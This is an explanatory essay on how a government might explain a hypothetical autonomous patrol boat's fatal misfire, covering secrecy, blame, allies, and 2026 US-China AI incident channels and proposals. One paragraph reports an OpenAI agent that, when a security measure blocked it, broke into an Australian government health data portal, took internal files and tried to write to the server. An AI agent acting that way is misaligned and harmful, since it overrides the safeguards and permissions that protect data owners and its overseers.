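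Some of these secrets go out of date quickly. The navy can change the threshold in minutes and may retrain the network within months, after which the old scores could mislead anyone who relied on them. A radar's range barely changes while the radar is in service. The navy can therefore disclose the old threshold at little risk once it has changed the setting on every boat, but it has good reason to protect the sensor data.

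Recalling the boats weakens the blockade, and the navy may not know when it can send them back. After an Osprey aircraft crashed off Japan in November 2023 and killed eight people, the United States grounded all its Ospreys for about three months. When it lifted the order, officials said they knew which part had failed but not why. The navy could use crewed ships in the meantime, if it has enough, though this would put sailors where the machines had been. It could also send the boats back out with a person approving each shot. This would weaken the blockade less than a recall, but it would also reassure the rival less, because the rival can't see from outside whether a person is approving the shots.

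### Who gets the blame at home

An explanation is harder to publish once a leader has given a different one. Donald Trump initially blamed Iran for the Minab strike, and any American official who has since described the evidence accurately has had to contradict the president. Just Security calls this a "political headwind" for the investigation. If a leader says only that the navy is looking into the shooting, investigators can report what happened without contradicting the leader.

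Once a government explains the incident, someone has to take responsibility. *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) lists programmers, procurement officers, operators, battlefield commanders and their superiors as candidates for criminal responsibility when AI leads people into a targeting mistake. Each would prefer an explanation that blames someone else. A government that blames the contractor may also need the contractor's engineers to run the replay, and the company may have an email warning the navy against a threshold of 0.90. Blaming the contractor also gains the government little legally, since the navy operated the boat.

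The rival may demand that someone go to prison, and the government that owns the system may find nobody to convict. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller has responded to this concern by comparing the mistakes of autonomous weapons with those people make. A reply, *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), describes how hard it is to attribute war crimes to people with little or no control over a weapon's targeting.

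An explanation can also cause trouble with allies. Japan, which also flies Ospreys, grounded its own after the 2023 crash. If an ally's patrol boats run the same network, its parliament will want to know why they are still at sea, and the ally will resent learning about the fault from the news. Countries that supply parts may react too. Zigane notes that states other than the victim may take lawful measures against serious violations of the laws of war, such as suspending exports of autonomous weapons and their components. She adds that they have been reluctant to, partly because of alliances and trade.

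### Telling the rival more than the public

A government can compromise by giving the rival a fuller private account and the public a shorter one. The rival's leaders get the facts while they are still deciding what to do, and the government's own leader avoids confessing on television. Diplomats can also state in writing that the private account does not affect either side's legal position.

However, this protects the owner's reputation better than its weapons, because the rival's navy is the reader best able to exploit details such as a sensor's range. To keep such details secret, the owner needs someone else to vouch for the result. The MH17 investigators faced a similar problem in 2016, when they relied on a short American memorandum about the launch site. The underlying intelligence stayed secret, but a Dutch prosecutor and Dutch military intelligence examined it and supported the memorandum's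 conclusion. The Netherlands is an American ally, whereas the patrol boat's owner would need an examiner that both it and its rival trust.

| Fact about the incident | Possible audience | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The boat fired, four people died, and the navy has found no order to attack | Everyone | The survivors already know most of this |
| All forty boats are returning to port | Everyone | The rival can watch them |
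| Loss of the link, operating mode, threshold | The rival | They help to show that nobody ordered the shots, and the navy can change the settings |
| Scores from the reruns | A neutral examiner | They suggest how to attack the boat safely |
| Full sensor ranges | A neutral examiner, if at all | The hardware will stay in service for years |

Each fingerprint covers a full minute of the log, so if the navy withholds the entry showing 2,100 metres, the rival can't check any of that minute. A navy that expects to withhold some entries should fingerprint every entry separately and then combine the fingerprints.

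A public account can be useful without sensitive numbers. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile and killed both crew members. The next year Britain published a summary of the inquiry, which said the Patriot's criteria for recognizing such missiles were too broad but did not disclose them.

Private accounts tend to become public, as Thomas Pickering's did in Beijing. The owner should therefore write a public version that leaves things out but doesn't contradict the private one. Secrecy can also hurt the rival's leaders, whose restraint may look like weakness if they accept evidence they can't show their citizens.

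### What silence costs

Withholding evidence doesn't stop others from reaching a verdict, as the UN mission's war-crime finding on Minab showed. If the Pentagon's unpublished report shows that the planners honestly thought they were attacking a military building, the United States has been withholding its best defense against the most serious charge.

Courts can also draw conclusions from what they are allowed to see. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and 44 sailors died. Britain could not prove directly what Albania had known about the mines, but the International Court of Justice let it rely on inference because Albania controlled the area. Britain refused to produce some of its own naval orders, citing secrecy, but the court did not hold this against it.

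But the International Law Commission recalls that the court did hold Albania responsible, because Albania must have known about the mines and had not warned passing ships. The patrol boat's owner could perhaps say that, before the first shooting, it didn't know its boats might misclassify warning shots at dawn as an attack. If it now keeps quiet and leaves the boats at sea, it won't have that excuse if another one fires on a cutter.

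## What have governments agreed or proposed for AI incidents?

No agreement covered Albania's mines, so its duty to warn passing ships came from general law. Much the same is true today for a navy with a faulty AI weapon, but this may be changing. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Researchers had been proposing similar arrangements for about five years, and their designs are much more detailed than anything the two governments have published.

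### How the channel came about

The channel grew out of slow official discussions between the US and China. *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) ("A US-China AI 'Turning Point'?"), from China's state broadcaster 央视新闻, traces them. The two governments agreed to hold talks on AI after their presidents met in San Francisco in 2023, and officials held the first session in Geneva in May 2024. In Lima that November, the presidents confirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that both countries should develop military AI prudently. When Trump visited China in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI.

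The incident channel came from trade negotiators. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan and left chip export controls out of the proposal, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes these exchanges as part of economic and trade consultations. The officials discussed early warnings of potential threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Nobody has reported that a defense official took part.

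Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. As the summit closed, Kelly and colleagues wrote that it had ended without a formal AI agreement. That is still a fair description, because the two presidents signed nothing on AI. Each government published its own list of results, which included one sentence about the channel.

### The two texts

The White House published the American list as a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Xinhua published the Chinese list as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), in which AI is the seventh of eight items. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents the White House's wording alongside that of China's State Council, which matches Xinhua's.

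| | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Their status | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| The channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

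The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. To most specialists, superintelligence means a system far more capable than any person. A Chinese duty officer told of an "SI incident" might look for a runaway frontier model when the sender meant that a small image network on a patrol boat had misread three flashes. The Americans and Chinese in the unofficial talks needed written glossaries to avoid this kind of confusion.

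Neither government defined "incident". According to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the two governments would alert each other to "serious incidents". The word "serious" doesn't appear in the September texts. Two recent cases show why the definition matters.

The first was a near miss at sea. 央视新闻 (CCTV News) relays a CNN report from September that American forces on patrol had prepared to board a merchant ship because of an intelligence report that it was carrying nuclear material. Shortly before they were due to board, an officer looked into the intelligence report and found that an analyst had written it with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. If the ship had been Chinese, Beijing would have wanted to know. But nobody was hurt and the ship sailed on, so Washington could decide there was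 no incident to report.

The other case was civilian. In June an AI agent from OpenAI was collecting Australian health data when a security measure blocked it. The agent broke into a government health institute's data portal, obtained internal files and tried to write to the server. OpenAI noticed only during a review in August, and told the Australians by email on 10 September. The disclosure took this long even though Australia is an American ally and OpenAI had no military secrets to protect. A government can't pass on a warning it hasn't received, so a channel for such incidents will be only as fast as companies are at detecting and reporting them.

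Neither text covers who will answer the line or how quickly. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. The nearest thing to a deadline is Bessent's wish for each side to be able to send "prompt" warnings about serious incidents involving its models.

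### Do military systems count?

The published wording neither includes nor excludes weapons. Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", which would fit the patrol boat case well. But Xi told Trump that the two countries could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI", and a navy whose boat has misfired is neither misusing AI nor acting maliciously. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* describes the channel as covering each country's superintelligence models, a phrase that suggests commercial chatbots more than naval guns.

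After the eight numbered items in the Chinese list, Xinhua adds that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". CBS News also reported two separate undertakings, a channel for AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications. This probably means that civilians will handle AI, while the armed forces will handle military incidents, including those that involve AI. If so, the unfinished memorandum would matter more to the patrol boat's owner than the AI channel.

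An incident like the patrol boat's belongs under both headings, so officials on each line might assume that the other line had sent the message. The two governments could address this with one sentence in the memorandum requiring whoever receives a report of an AI-involved military incident to copy it to the other line at once.

### Is the channel working?

Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told 央视新闻 in a programme published on 5 October that, as he understood it, the channel had begun to operate. Later reports suggest that it had not. On 10 November Bessent was still saying that the two sides had agreed to establish it. The next day the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix (凤凰网) reported in *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) that the United States hoped to build a risk-notification channel with China. On 12 November EconoTimes described the channel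 as still under development.

Bessent presented the proposal to the Chinese, so his account should carry more weight than Rudd's. Rudd may have meant only that officials had started exchanging messages about how the channel would work. There has since been no public sign that the channel has opened, and neither government has reported sending even a test message.

### What was agreed in Shenzhen

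Trump and Xi had their next opportunity on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Beforehand, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that their talks would cover methods of testing models as well as the alert channel. The statement that followed was about weapons. In Washington the next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, quotes three versions of the commitment from that interview.

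| Bessent's words | Would the patrol boat's shots break the promise? |
|---|---|
| "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | Yes, if firing counts as a decision of its own |
| "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" | Probably not, because 22 rounds at one cutter is hardly a major action |
| "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | No, because people sent the boat on patrol |

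The first version is much broader than the other two. None of the three would have prevented the strike on the school at Minab, because humans approved it, according to Admiral Cooper.

"Involved" is also vague, and China has taken a narrow view of which weapons lack human involvement. In a 2022 working paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, it described the unacceptable kind by five features, including the absence of human control throughout the task and the impossibility of stopping the weapon once it has started. A boat that headquarters launches and can order home falls outside that description, although headquarters couldn't have stopped this one during the six minutes when the link was down. Both governments could sincerely say that a human must be involved and still disagree about whether one had been.

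Voice of America reported in November that the agreement Bessent described appeared in no written statement released after the talks. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), and Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without describing any. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted more than a week after the meeting that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The promise made in Lima two years earlier covered only nuclear weapons, but both governments included it in their published accounts of that meeting.

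Even an unwritten promise can affect a claim that an incident was an accident, probably for the worse. If the patrol boat's owner has said publicly that humans are always involved, it can't easily explain that no human was involved this time. The rival would cite the broadest of the three versions of the promise and accuse the owner of breaking its word, while the owner would fall back on the narrowest. The two sides would be arguing about a television interview when they should be comparing radar tracks.

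The politics around the promise were not encouraging either. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that the two leaders took those opposing positions on the day of the meeting. Three days earlier, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the military understanding, but in the same interview he called an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put the promise in writing.

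### How Chinese commentary presents it

Chinese official media have been warmer about the channel than the Americans have. 央视新闻 (CCTV News) called it an important breakthrough because it turned an agreement in principle into a regular mechanism for sudden incidents. A China Economic Net commentary, *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026) ("Jointly Promoting the Healthy and Orderly Development of Global AI"), suggests that the dialogue cover limits on AI use, control of AI systems, malicious use and the handling of sudden dangers. It says shared experience and joint assessment would reduce misjudgment. The commentary doesn't mention weapons.

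The commentary does mention trade, arguing that closed doors and technological barriers raise the cost of innovation and leave less room for the two countries to cooperate. The American side had deliberately kept chips out of the proposal, so the two governments may expect different things from the channel. If Beijing regards it as one part of a better technological relationship, new chip restrictions give it a reason to stop using the channel, as it has with earlier ones. This guess about Chinese motives rests on one newspaper-style commentary, and Beijing went ahead with the Shenzhen meeting three days after the latest restrictions.

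### An agreement about how machines behave

The oldest detailed proposal, and the most focused on the military, came from Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American specialists in autonomous weapons. In *AI and International Stability*, a 2021 paper for the Center for a New American Security, they suggested an international autonomous incidents agreement modeled on the 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies. Lauren Kahn argued for one again in her 2023 article on ground rules. The agreement would cover autonomous military machines, chiefly at sea and in the air, and would aim partly to reduce doubt about how far anyone intended what a machine did.

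Rules for software have to specify numbers, whereas the 1972 agreement could tell captains to remain well clear and leave the rest to seamanship. For the blockade, the two navies might agree that crewed ships stay at least 1,500 metres (an invented figure) from an uncrewed boat, and that the boat never fires automatically at anything further away. After the shooting, they would first establish how far away the cutter was, which both vessels' radars recorded. If it was 1,600 metres away, the owner can admit within the hour that its boat broke a particular rule, without having to explain the score of 0.93.

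That seems to me the best argument for the proposal, since it replaces a question about the inside of a neural network with one that can be answered using data from two radars. If the cutter had come within 1,500 metres, the rule would have helped the owner instead, because the cutter's captain would have broken it first.

The agreement would disadvantage the navy with the machines, which would have to reveal the distance at which its boats may open fire. A rival could then stay just outside that distance and study them. Inspectors would have trouble confirming that the software obeyed the limit. The agreement would also be hard to negotiate during a blockade, since a government that considers the blockade illegal won't want to sign rules for running it safely.

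China and the United States could build on a 2014 memorandum between their defense departments that sets rules of behavior for ships and aircraft that meet. But the memorandum is addressed to commanding officers and has no rules for software that decides when to fire.

### A civilian line that assigns no blame

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, has proposed a notification channel, designed by Karson and Koh, to address the communication problem. The channel would be civilian and voluntary, and its alerts would not say who was responsible for an incident. It would sort incidents into three tiers, which are meant to address a question the September texts avoid, how to handle incidents of different severity. A near miss like the merchant ship incident shouldn't produce the same message as a shooting that kills four people, or go to the same people.

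Leaving out attribution makes sense for incidents that nobody has traced. Suppose an AI agent is breaking into power companies in several countries, and Washington suspects that it runs on a stolen American model. American officials could describe the agent's methods to Beijing without first establishing whose agent it was or admitting anything. Government lawyers would also find such a message easier to approve, and many explanations have stalled while awaiting approval.

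The patrol boat case differs because everyone knows whose boat it was. The rival wants to know whether anyone ordered the shots, and a message that avoids responsibility can't include that. The owner could still use the line to report the time, place, software version and recall. It would have to send the statement about orders another way, unless the two governments agreed to treat "we have found no order" as a fact about the incident rather than attribution.

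When reporting is voluntary, a rival also learns little from the absence of an alert. But governments are more likely to join a scheme that lets them stay silent, and without inspectors, they could easily evade a mandatory one anyway.

The institute's later proposal, Godek and Elmgren's risk and incident dialogue, adds military subgroups and a review after each incident. A review is better suited than an alert to questions that take longer to answer, such as why the system acted as it did and whether it will do so again. But a review is in tension with a channel that assigns no blame, because an officer who suspects that an alert will be used as evidence in a later review will write as little as possible. The two governments could separate safety from blame, as air accident investigations do, by agreeing that nothing in an alert counts as an admission.

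| | Autonomous incidents agreement | Karson and Koh's channel | Godek and Elmgren's dialogue | Channel announced in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Armed forces, on the 1972 model | Civilian agencies | Officials, with military subgroups | Not announced; the US Treasury proposed it |
| What it covers | Military machines that act by themselves | AI incidents in three tiers | AI risks and incidents, including military ones | "SI incidents" or "AI incidents" |
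| Responsibility | Aims to clarify what people intended | Left out of alerts | Likely to come up in reviews | Not announced |
| Main use for the patrol boat | Rules that radar data can test | A quick first message | Studying the fault afterwards | Unclear |

### Civilian or military hosts?

China has cancelled military dialogues, which supports Karson and Koh's preference for a civilian host. But civilian staff don't know where the boats are and can't recall them or warn the cutters. Under an autonomous incidents agreement, the contacts would be officers who understand the incident, but they may have orders not to answer the phone.

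Neither civilians nor the military should handle every incident. Civilians should handle an AI agent in a hospital's computers, but navies should handle a boat that has just fired, because they have minutes rather than days to respond. I would send the first facts about a weapon over the military line and the same message over the civilian line as a backup, since sending it twice takes little effort.

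Whoever hosts the line needs practice. In the title of their article, Kelly and colleagues call for "a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis, and the older risk reduction centers kept up theirs through routine messages. Washington and Beijing could begin with incidents that cause little embarrassment, such as a false identification that an officer caught in time. The institute that published Kelly and colleagues' article also runs CATALINK, a project to build a resilient global communications system for preventing conflict. That system could help if the ordinary links fail, but not if a government has decided not to answer.

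### Multilateral texts

Agreements among larger groups of states contain even less about incidents. The most relevant is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023. More than fifty states have since endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The declaration isn't legally binding, but endorsing states agree to document military AI so that their own defense personnel can audit it, and to build in safeguards such as the ability to detect unintended behavior and switch a system off.

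The first measure should leave the patrol boat's owner with usable records, and the second might have stopped the gun after the first round. The declaration makes explanation easier for a government that already wants to explain, but it doesn't require a state to tell anyone else about a failure or to show the records to the country whose citizens died.

The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2019 the states involved adopted eleven guiding principles. One requires accountability through a responsible chain of human command, and another makes risk assessment part of designing and deploying a weapon. None deals with incident logs, notification or joint investigation.

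In 2023 the states mandated their group of experts to work out the elements of a possible agreement and report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so any one of the major military powers can block a provision it dislikes. At least one would probably block a duty to open a weapon's log to foreign investigators. Governments might agree just to keep a log, because the American directive and the 2023 declaration are already steps toward that and the burden on them would be very small.
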